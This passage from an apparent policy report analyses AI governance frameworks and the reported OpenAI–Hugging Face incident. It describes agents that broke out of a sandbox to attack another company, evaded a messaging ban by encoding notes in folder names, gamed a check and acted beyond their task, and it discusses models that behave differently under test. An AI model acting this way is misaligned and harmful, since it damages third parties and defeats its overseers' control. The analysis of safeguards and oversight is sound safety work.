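The evidence on public adoption is mixed. The essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how many hours people spend using AI and how expensive early computers were. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely normal way.

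AI agents fit the pattern less well. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts them with Waymo's self-driving cars, which the company developed for over a decade before opening its driverless taxi service to the public. Companies have released agents that are far less reliable than they are capable. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now, but expects it to close. The gap also offers less protection against hacking than it does in ordinary work, where a company will not rely on an agent that fails nine times out of ten, because an attacker that can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

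The biggest exception is AI developers. They don't have to wait for a product launch or persuade customers to change their habits, and they already use agents on research that shapes future models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model this way is far shorter than the 40 years electricity took.

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to arise mainly from deployment, not development, but the July attack began in a developer's internal evaluation. They now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This concession also matters for policy, because the original essay endorsed regulators' emphasis on how people use AI over how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. Rules that apply only once people are using a system would come too late for an agent that escapes during a test.

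### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think two common approaches to controlling AI are too extreme. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI. Requiring a person to approve every action loses much of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without checking them or falls behind a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They also recommend making actions reversible where possible.

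These safeguards can work without the system's cooperation if engineers build them outside it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible because the sandboxes shared a server and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. The attack therefore provides little evidence about how well good controls would work.

The OpenAI incident is better evidence about whether companies will use such controls. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that companies would keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be worth using. They now admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI had little commercial reason to contain a prototype it was not selling, and much of the harm fell on another company. "AI as Normal Technology" describes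 the same problem in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where businesses neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

OpenAI's first attempt at a repair also shows why controlling agents is harder than fixing ordinary software, since agents, unlike ordinary bugs, can find ways around a fix. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the company stopped the agents from posting messages after a security incident on 4 July, but they got around this by using folder names.

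Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point and no longer treat control as applying old security methods to a new problem. They call for more research on controlling capable agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities. Their critics at the AI Futures Project reject the idea that control is enough without alignment. Much of this disagreement is about how quickly agents will improve, since a sandbox that contains current agents may fail to contain those built a year later.

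### What the essay holds about misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that alignment is solved. They define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they acknowledge everyday examples, such as chatbots that produce toxic answers. They note that leading models had shown some deception by 2025. They call misalignment speculative only when it leads to catastrophe, and they consider catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss.

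"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk "speculative" when the true risk may be zero and more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

This comparison is useful, but a model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it recognises a test. The risk from AI also depends on what developers decide to build, so even a reliable finding about today's models might not apply to the next ones.

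Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the possibility that a system might behave well until it has enough power to do harm. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and argue that developers have advantages over a deceptive model because they can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. These advantages are real, but the possibility of deception weakens the argument from slow adoption. The paperclip robot fails its early trials because it is clumsy, while a deceptive system would pass them and be given more access after each success.

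The July agents knowingly broke the limits of their task, so they were not clumsy in that way either. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company while trying to fool a check that did not exist.

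"AI as Normal Technology" defends the controllability assumption without assuming alignment. It accepts that a system may have the wrong goals and argues that people can still keep it from gaining the power to act on those goals. This position is stronger than that of a framework whose safeguards work only if the system obeys.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks. Resilience is the capacity to deal with harm, including by preparing so that a shock does less damage. Their proposals include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistle-blowers, and more technical expertise in government. They recommend these measures whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

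"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that the knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to work, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure. If thousands of products relied on one model, a flaw in it would affect them all. It also argues that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

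"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that encouraging competition and open models would spread power more widely if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and preparing to change course. The AI Futures Project objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and giving them lower priority. This objection has more force against the paper's opposition to licences than against its support for incident reporting, which helps with speculative risks too.

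### A security failure or an alignment failure?

In their September reply, Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between security experts, who mostly blamed OpenAI's poor precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly saw a crisis of alignment. They side with the security experts on the main point, calling such incidents "primarily a security story". OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

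These accounts are compatible because OpenAI explains why the agents attacked, while Kapoor and Narayanan mainly consider what to do about it. They think extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. That may be true of current agents, whose escape routes people can still find and close.

They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) share this concern for responsibility in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, and warn that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour may end up supplying the company with a defence.

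Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that events have confirmed their claim that AI progress is continuous enough to give people warning. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The July attack fits this claim well, but the evidence is subject to a selection effect, because it would exclude any agent that hid its tracks successfully. Some warnings, such as the one about RubyGems, also arrived late.

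In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will test for this, among other things. In its founders' first results, expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written. But that same day, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up research, based on what it expected from future models. Policymakers who adopt the framework may therefore need to decide soon what they would do if it stopped being correct.

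### Regulating uses instead of models

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also want to focus regulation on use, but they accept that alignment is unsolved. The two New York University professors think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology, so they argue that governments should set precise rules for each use of AI, alongside monitoring by the companies.

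Dhar and Sedoc base their argument on their experience with DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Without new information, Damodaran gives the same answer each time he values a company, but DBOT's answers vary. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc would trust it much less if that figure were 30%. They want regulators to ask how much variation is acceptable for each purpose, since a house designer might welcome some but a mental health patient would not.

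The rules would differ accordingly. A financial application might have to disclose how much its answers vary, and an AI companion might need to verify users' ages and detect when someone is at risk. Dhar and Sedoc compare this with the finance industry, where fines in the 1990s and later laws led firms to create compliance departments.

This approach does not need an aligned model. An age check that runs in separate software works regardless of the model's goals, and a regulator can keep AI out of jobs it cannot do safely. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is more demanding in this respect because it needs control methods to keep improving as agents improve.

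However, variation is a poor measure of misalignment. Suppose DBOT learned that its users preferred optimistic valuations and raised every price by the same 20%. Its valuations would vary no more than before, so it would still meet a limit on variation even though every valuation was wrong.

Regulating use also depends on people choosing the uses. Dhar and Sedoc begin with a report that Anthropic's agents had exploited flaws in government websites, but a rule on uses would not clearly prevent this. A person can give an agent a permitted task, and the agent can still choose a forbidden way to do it. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. Regulators could treat internal testing as a use and set rules for it, but all of Dhar and Sedoc's example rules concern products that people use.

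The comparison with finance in "AI as Normal Technology" may be more helpful here than the paper's focus on variation. Some traders hide losses from their employers, so a good compliance department checks independent records rather than relying on traders to report their own violations. It also limits how much any one trader can risk. Similar rules for AI agents would cover the means they use as well as the purposes people give them.

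### Which resilience measures would still work?

The most dependable measures work the same way whether the attacker is a criminal or a misaligned model. If Hugging Face had revoked its exposed credentials earlier, for example, it would have closed that route to both. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, which it did without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents had already taken data by then, but this is still good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main defences should lie outside the model. The company's chief executive also wanted two things that would help against people as well as AI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that these were $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences and the release of details about the attack.

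Using AI for defence is less certain to work. Commercial models' safety filters hindered Hugging Face when it analysed the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on models can disarm defenders. But a defending model might have the same fault as the attacking model, or cooperate with it, as copies of OpenAI's models did with one another. Open models also have a serious disadvantage, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies if the model turns out to be misaligned.

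Incident reports, whistle-blowers and early-warning systems help only after somebody has noticed a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels for governments and companies. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several incidents "in production", meaning in systems people are using. Measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment are signs of level 4. A problem found in an internal evaluation might not count towards level 3, and a model that concealed its behaviour successfully would not trigger level 4 until it did harm.

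Emergency plans are more useful than liability once an attack is under way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends stronger security for model weights, which could make it harder for a model to copy itself if it restricts the model as well as thieves.

Recovery is the hardest part to rely on. A company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but a misaligned system might have left hidden copies that reactivate once people relax their defences. Resilience also requires institutions that survive the attack and can repair the damage. Resilience would help little after a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor give that possibility less weight because they think the risk may turn out to be zero.

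## How the frameworks differ in risks, safeguards and robustness

The eight cases differ on four of the five questions. They are alike on the fifth, testing, because a system that behaves differently when tested could pass under all of them.

| Case | Can the system be the source of a threat? | Do safeguards work if the system opposes them? | Could a system that behaves differently when tested pass? | Do duties begin before release? | What must happen after control fails? |
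|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles and UNESCO recommendation | OECD: yes, since 2024. UNESCO: largely no. | OECD: only if people build them outside the system. UNESCO: no. | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | OECD: a way to stop the system, with nobody assigned to use it. UNESCO: redress, but no containment. |
| NIST framework | Not named, but the wording on shutdown covers it | Mostly no, though later guidance from other bodies adds outside limits | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | Somebody has the job of switching the system off (voluntary) |
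| EU high-risk rules | Not named, but the wording is broad enough | Only if the overseer notices a problem and the system can't block the response | Yes | Yes, for systems headed for market or use, starting in December 2027 | Suspend use in some cases and report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Good sandboxes do; several other measures depend on the model | Yes, but with more difficulty | Yes for models headed for release; disputed for prototypes | Report within days and restrict the model if necessary, with no deadline for containment |
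| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic | The company chooses them | Yes | Yes, including internal use | Report, but usually only after serious harm |
| Company frameworks | Yes | The firmest ones guard against users | Yes | Partly | The company mostly decides |
| China's framework | Yes | Some do | Yes, but with more difficulty | Yes, but voluntary | Emergency plans and drills (voluntary) |
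| *AI as Normal Technology* | Yes | Mostly, if engineers build them outside the model | Yes | Not a priority until the authors' 2026 reply | Resilience measures, but an essay imposes no duties |

### Patterns in the answers

Whether drafters name misalignment does not reliably predict what they require when it happens. California's legislators named the risk of a model evading its developer's control but did not require anyone to contain such a model. NIST never names misalignment, yet it asks organisations to decide who will switch a system off. Companies have more reason to fight a duty to stop a system or report on it than the addition of a risk to a list, because the duty burdens them more.

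The frameworks that cover the earliest stages of development tend to be unenforceable. The OECD, UNESCO, NIST and TC260 could all include the design stage without much resistance because compliance is voluntary. The EU's rules are binding, and most apply when a system is placed on the market. This gives regulators a clear point at which to intervene but leaves it uncertain whether prototypes are covered. California's law is an exception among binding rules because it covers internal use.

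The uniform answers on testing have a different cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that challenge established risk management from failures to carry out agreed practices. Testing belongs with the challenges, because ordinary risk management assumes that a system does not react to being measured. When OpenAI failed to monitor its agents' reasoning in July, it failed to carry out a known practice, and a better theory of testing would not have prevented that.

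### How many risk lists include misalignment

Researchers at MIT collect published lists of AI risks in a database called the AI Risk Repository. It now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that 48% of the 65 documents then in the database included "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Such entries made up 7% of all risks.

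The share of frameworks that include the risk is probably similar in the current collection. Slattery and colleagues left out two documents with nothing to classify, so 48% means 30 out of 63. Nine more frameworks were added in December 2025, so the share is now between 42%, if none of them includes the risk, and 54%, if all of them do. At least two of the nine have a category for loss of control, judging by the descriptions in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

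The classification method could have made the figure too high or too low. One reviewer placed each risk in the best-fitting of 24 categories, following the original wording as closely as possible, and a document counted if it had a single entry in the relevant category. That category's definition is broad and includes systems that conflict with "ethical standards", so a document could count without discussing a system that works against its operators. But each risk could go in only one category, so some descriptions of misaligned AI may have been placed under "dangerous capabilities" instead. The reviewer found the risk in the first version of China's framework but not in NIST's 2024 profile. This matches a closer reading of both documents.

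Published risk lists therefore do not neglect misalignment. The average document covered 8 of the 24 categories, so the average category appeared in a third of documents. Misalignment appeared in more than a third, but less often than discrimination (63%) or loss of privacy (59%). However, more than half of the documents came from universities, whose researchers can list a risk without having to regulate it.

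Evidence on laws and official guidance is rougher. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against the same 24 risks. The five best-covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. AI pursuing its own goals was in neither the top five nor the bottom five for coverage. Most of the documents are American, many are only proposals, and the language model's ratings tended to overstate how much they covered.

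Two other gaps in the lists matter more for an incident like the one in July. Slattery and colleagues found that only 13% of risks arose before deployment and 62% after. They took deployment to mean use by customers, so an attack during an internal evaluation would fall in the 13%. Risks from interactions between AI systems, including collusion, appeared in only 5% of the documents and were among the five risks that the governance documents covered least.

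How often documents include a risk is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who put dangerous capabilities among the five most likely sources of severe harm over the next five years. Only a quarter of the documents in the repository had included that risk.

Commercial interest may explain some of the differences between company frameworks and the others. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that company frameworks handle risks best when controlling them lets companies keep expanding, and ignore risks such as market concentration and job losses. The argument fits these omissions, but it doesn't explain as well why companies make firmer promises about misuse than about misalignment, since a company that sells agents has a strong reason to want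 obedient ones. A better explanation is that misalignment is hard to measure, and a company will hesitate to guarantee something it cannot check.

### Which safeguards need a cooperative system

Safeguards differ in how much they ask of the system they are meant to restrain:

| Does the safeguard need cooperation? | Examples | What decides whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Asking an agent what it did; a stop command that the agent has to carry out; expecting agents to report problems; approval by another copy of the same model | Whether the system is willing |
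| It depends on the details | Sandboxes; human approval; monitoring of written reasoning; tests before release | Whether the system can find a gap, recognise the check or influence the person doing it |
| No | Permissions that other software enforces; revoking credentials; cutting off power or network access; a government order to withhold a model | Whether people act in time and cover every copy and route |

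Safeguards that don't depend on an agent's cooperation tend to make the agent less useful. An agent with no permissions is very safe but can do almost no work, so companies will always be tempted to grant it more.

How much protection a governance framework's human oversight provides depends mostly on how it is implemented. Suppose a person must approve an AI agent's money transfers. If the bank's software blocks each transfer until the person has seen the bank's own record of the amount and recipient, the agent cannot make the payment alone or misdescribe it. If the agent writes the summary that the person reads and then makes the payment itself, the approval protects against little besides honest errors. Both arrangements could satisfy a rule that only requires human approval.

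This makes it hard to judge the OECD's clause on stopping a system, Article 14 of the EU AI Act or China's "controllability" from the wording alone. Drafters could remove much of the doubt by requiring companies to test each safeguard against a system that resists. A tester could play the system, or engineers could instruct a model to get around the safeguard. A stop button that worked only on a compliant model would fail this test. A model can pass an ordinary safety test by behaving well, but that would not affect the result here, because this test measures the safeguard.

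### When several safeguards fail together

Companies often use several layers of protection, reasoning that all of them are unlikely to fail at once. This reasoning depends heavily on the failures being unrelated, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. Now let *m* be the chance that the system works against the safeguards, and *s* the chance that a system doing so gets past all three. Then:

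chance of total failure = *ms* + (1 − *m*)(0.1)³

If *m* is 2% and *s* is 50%, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times as high as before. The 2% of cases in which the system is an opponent account for roughly nine-tenths of the total failures. Changing one number at a time gives an idea of which improvements would help:

| Invented case | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| The system never works against the safeguards | 0.1% |
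| *m* = 2%, *s* = 50% | 1.1% |
| The same, but each safeguard fails by accident only one time in 100 | 1.0% |
| *m* falls to 1%, *s* stays at 50% | 0.6% |
| *m* stays at 2%, *s* falls to 10% | 0.3% |

Making every safeguard ten times more reliable against accidents barely changes the total, but making one of them work against an opponent changes it a lot. If all three safeguards need the system's cooperation, an opponent gets past them every time and *s* is 100%. Replacing one with an outside barrier that fails one time in ten against an opponent lowers *s* to 10%.

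The formula leaves out a great deal. Nobody has a reliable figure for *m* or *s*, and both may change. Training a model against its monitors could lower *m* by removing bad behaviour, or raise *s* by teaching the model to hide it. Misalignment comes in degrees, but the formula treats a system whose goal is a better test score the same as one whose goal is permanent escape. It also omits how much harm each failure does and whether people can recover.

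Repeated attempts increase the risk. A system with a 10% chance of success on each try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, they may also share the same fault, so *m* describes the whole group rather than each agent separately.

The starting figure of 0.1% exaggerates the contrast, though. It is too optimistic because ordinary failures are often related too, for example when one tired employee is responsible for all three safeguards. If accidents alone defeated all three in 1% of cases, a system working against the safeguards would only double the total, to about 2%. The same invented values of *m* and *s* can therefore make the increase look alarming or modest, depending on how good the ordinary safeguards were.

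### Capability or institutional design?

Frameworks for frontier models might do badly on testing because the models are so capable or because companies and lawmakers designed the frameworks poorly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements, ordered by how far an AI system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The order runs from risk scores in American criminal courts, through US medical device regulation and the EU AI Act, to Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost also assessed international nuclear inspections as a possible model.

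Rost found that overseers fail to understand systems for different reasons at different points on this scale. One widely used court tool predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do, and its workings are hidden mainly because they are a trade secret. A court could fix that by ordering the company to disclose them. Disclosure helps much less with a frontier model that can detect when it is being tested, because even full access to its weights and training records would not be enough to establish how it will behave. This supports the view that the frameworks' answers on testing are uniform more because of the technology than because of careless drafting.

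Rost acknowledges that a simple system that gamed its own evaluation would count against this account. The hiring program that learns to recognise invented CVs would be such a system, but it is hypothetical. If researchers found a real case, regulators would have reason to worry about deceptive test results from systems well below the frontier.

Rost also rated each arrangement on six qualities, such as accountability and whether anyone outside has the means and authority to correct or halt the system. Medical device regulation did best on accountability and correction, partly because the regulator can recall products. Company commitments failed on four of the six. But the most capable systems in the sample also had the weakest institutions, so Rost could not tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the failures. The commitments may be weak simply because the companies wrote them.

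The EU code, SB 53 and the company frameworks help to separate these explanations because they apply to many of the same models, which holds capability roughly constant. They still differ on what happens after a failure. The code's five-day reporting rule fits the July attack, while a California official concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. That difference must come from design. All three share the same weakness in testing, and capability remains the better explanation for it. Three overlapping cases are modest evidence, and Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgements on a scale Rost developed.

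Rost's scores for correction measure authority over companies. The EU AI Act receives "adequate" because authorities can withdraw a system from the market, and Britain's institute receives "failing" because it cannot compel a company to do anything. A regulator with full authority can order a company to shut down its agents, but the order only works if the company is able to shut them down.

Nuclear inspection avoids part of this problem. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being as capable as the people who built the plant. AI evaluators can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that the model lacks it. Rost therefore doubts that an international AI inspectorate could simply copy the nuclear system.

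### Can outsiders detect a loss of control?

Another approach is to look for traces that an AI system leaves, much as nuclear inspectors do. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, weapons monitoring and AI safety, and identified 12 such traces. The traces include conversations that users post online, unexpected connections between computers, and differences between what an agent tells its operators and what it does.

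The specialists thought the two behavioural signs easiest to act on were an agent doing far more than its task requires and an agent applying great skill to a trivial goal. Both signs fit the July attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to find out how a test was scored. This is encouraging because Bollinger and colleagues published their list in June, before the attack.

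Bollinger and colleagues' priorities look less well founded. They recommended concentrating first on agents that an organisation has deliberately installed and that go beyond their instructions, because agents can already do this. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services agent assigned to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They considered an agent that escapes and gathers resources a more distant danger. Less than three weeks after they published, OpenAI's agents did much of this, although they kept running on OpenAI's own systems.

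For the same reason, network traffic to suppliers of computing power, the signal the specialists trusted most, would probably have revealed little in July. A frontier agent needs a great deal of computing power to reason, and only a few cloud companies supply it, so unusual traffic to them could expose an escaped agent. But agents still running inside an AI company look like ordinary research. Hugging Face caught the intrusion by watching its own servers.

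Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most useful records belong to companies. They propose an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and can work with government institutes to get access to private data.

They also conclude that current governance frameworks "are not designed for loss of control". This is too sweeping for the EU code, which requires companies to assess that risk, but their reasons apply well to other frameworks. The EU's high-risk rules cover harms a provider can foresee, and the OECD and UNESCO rely on voluntary compliance. NIST's approach improves with experience, which is of little use after an irreversible failure.

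One of their findings applies to every framework that relies on people. As agents prove useful, their operators check the results less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Human safeguards that a company tested in January may therefore be weaker by June, so *s* in the calculation can rise even if the system doesn't change.

### Starting duties in development

Lawmakers can change when duties begin and what happens after a failure, though better rules cannot make a test result more conclusive. They could require developers of the largest models to secure and monitor their systems from the start of training. SB 53 already covers companies at this stage. EU lawmakers could clarify that the research exemption does not apply to a model that can reach other people's computers.

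It would be better to set conditions for risky experiments than to approve every experiment in advance, which would be slow and mostly pointless. The conditions could include separate networks for each group of agents and live monitoring whenever developers switch off a model's filters. The US medical device regulator's "predetermined change control plan" is a useful precedent. Under such a plan, the manufacturer and regulator agree in advance which changes to a device are acceptable and which will trigger a new review. An AI developer could agree that giving a model new tools or internet access requires a fresh check. Monitoring would still be necessary, because this agreement would not catch a change in the model's tendencies that nobody had noticed.

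Regulating models during development would make research slower and more expensive, as OpenAI found with its own new measures. Applying the rules only above a computing threshold would exempt most companies, but it would also miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Regulators would need staff who understand unfinished models. They would also hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. If their budgets did not grow, they might have to neglect products already in use. Rost notes that medical device regulation is already weaker after approval than before it, and that the agency responsible has lost about 15% of its workforce.

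The burden is reasonable for the few companies that train frontier models, because their prototypes can break into other organisations and the people harmed have no say in how those companies run their tests.

### Reporting near misses

Near misses, such as a failed attempt to break into another company, are one of the few sources of evidence about how often systems work against their safeguards (*m* in the calculation). This evidence is incomplete because the best-hidden attempts are the least likely to be reported. Near misses become more important as safeguards improve. A regulator that hears only about successes misses half of the attempts if an opposing system succeeds half the time, and nine-tenths of them if it succeeds one time in ten.

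The main drawback is the number of reports. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 companies each sent the EU's AI Office 80 reports a year, roughly the number of incidents OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California investigators. The 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit would each receive about 33 reports a year. They could read that many short notices but could not investigate them all.

Lawmakers could require prompt notice only of escapes from a sandbox and attempts on other organisations' systems, and let companies report other misbehaviour in a periodic summary. The summaries would matter because a sharp rise in attempts is a warning even if every attempt fails. Regulators would have to keep some details confidential, since a report on how an agent nearly escaped could help a hacker.

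To keep companies from searching less thoroughly for problems, lawmakers could combine the minimum testing that Arnold and Llerena propose with some protection from penalties for companies that promptly report a harmless event. A careless company could use that protection to avoid punishment for a near miss it should have prevented, so the protection should cover only the reporting, not any earlier negligence.

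### Planning for failed control

A response plan for failed control should specify who can stop a system, what event obliges them to stop it and how they will do so without relying on the system. It should also cover how to find other copies and warn victims, which neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires.

Fixed triggers would be especially useful. For example, a plan could have required OpenAI's on-call staff to pause the suspicious run in June because its agents had opened an unapproved channel. Staff would then have had to justify restarting the run rather than stopping it.

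Such triggers will sometimes stop harmless work. In an internal test, this may waste a few hours of research and computing time, which is acceptable if the alternative is an attack on another company. But stopping a model that hospitals or banks use every day could itself do serious harm. Companies should therefore set a lower threshold for pausing tests than for shutting down products, and arrange substitutes for the products that people cannot do without.

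The power to shut down a widely used system is also a target. A criminal who gained access to it could cause the disruption the plan was meant to limit, so companies would have to protect it and ensure that no one could use it alone except in the most urgent cases. They should also keep the details of the plan from the models, because a misaligned agent that had read it could prepare for it.

Rehearsals would take staff away from other work, but a plan that nobody has practised may fail for trivial reasons, such as an out-of-date phone number. A useful drill would assume that the system resists, its logs may be false, a copy may be running elsewhere and earlier versions have the same fault. A company in that situation would have to work without the model for weeks or months. Keeping enough people and older software to do this may be the largest cost for companies that already depend on agents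 to write their code and guard their networks.
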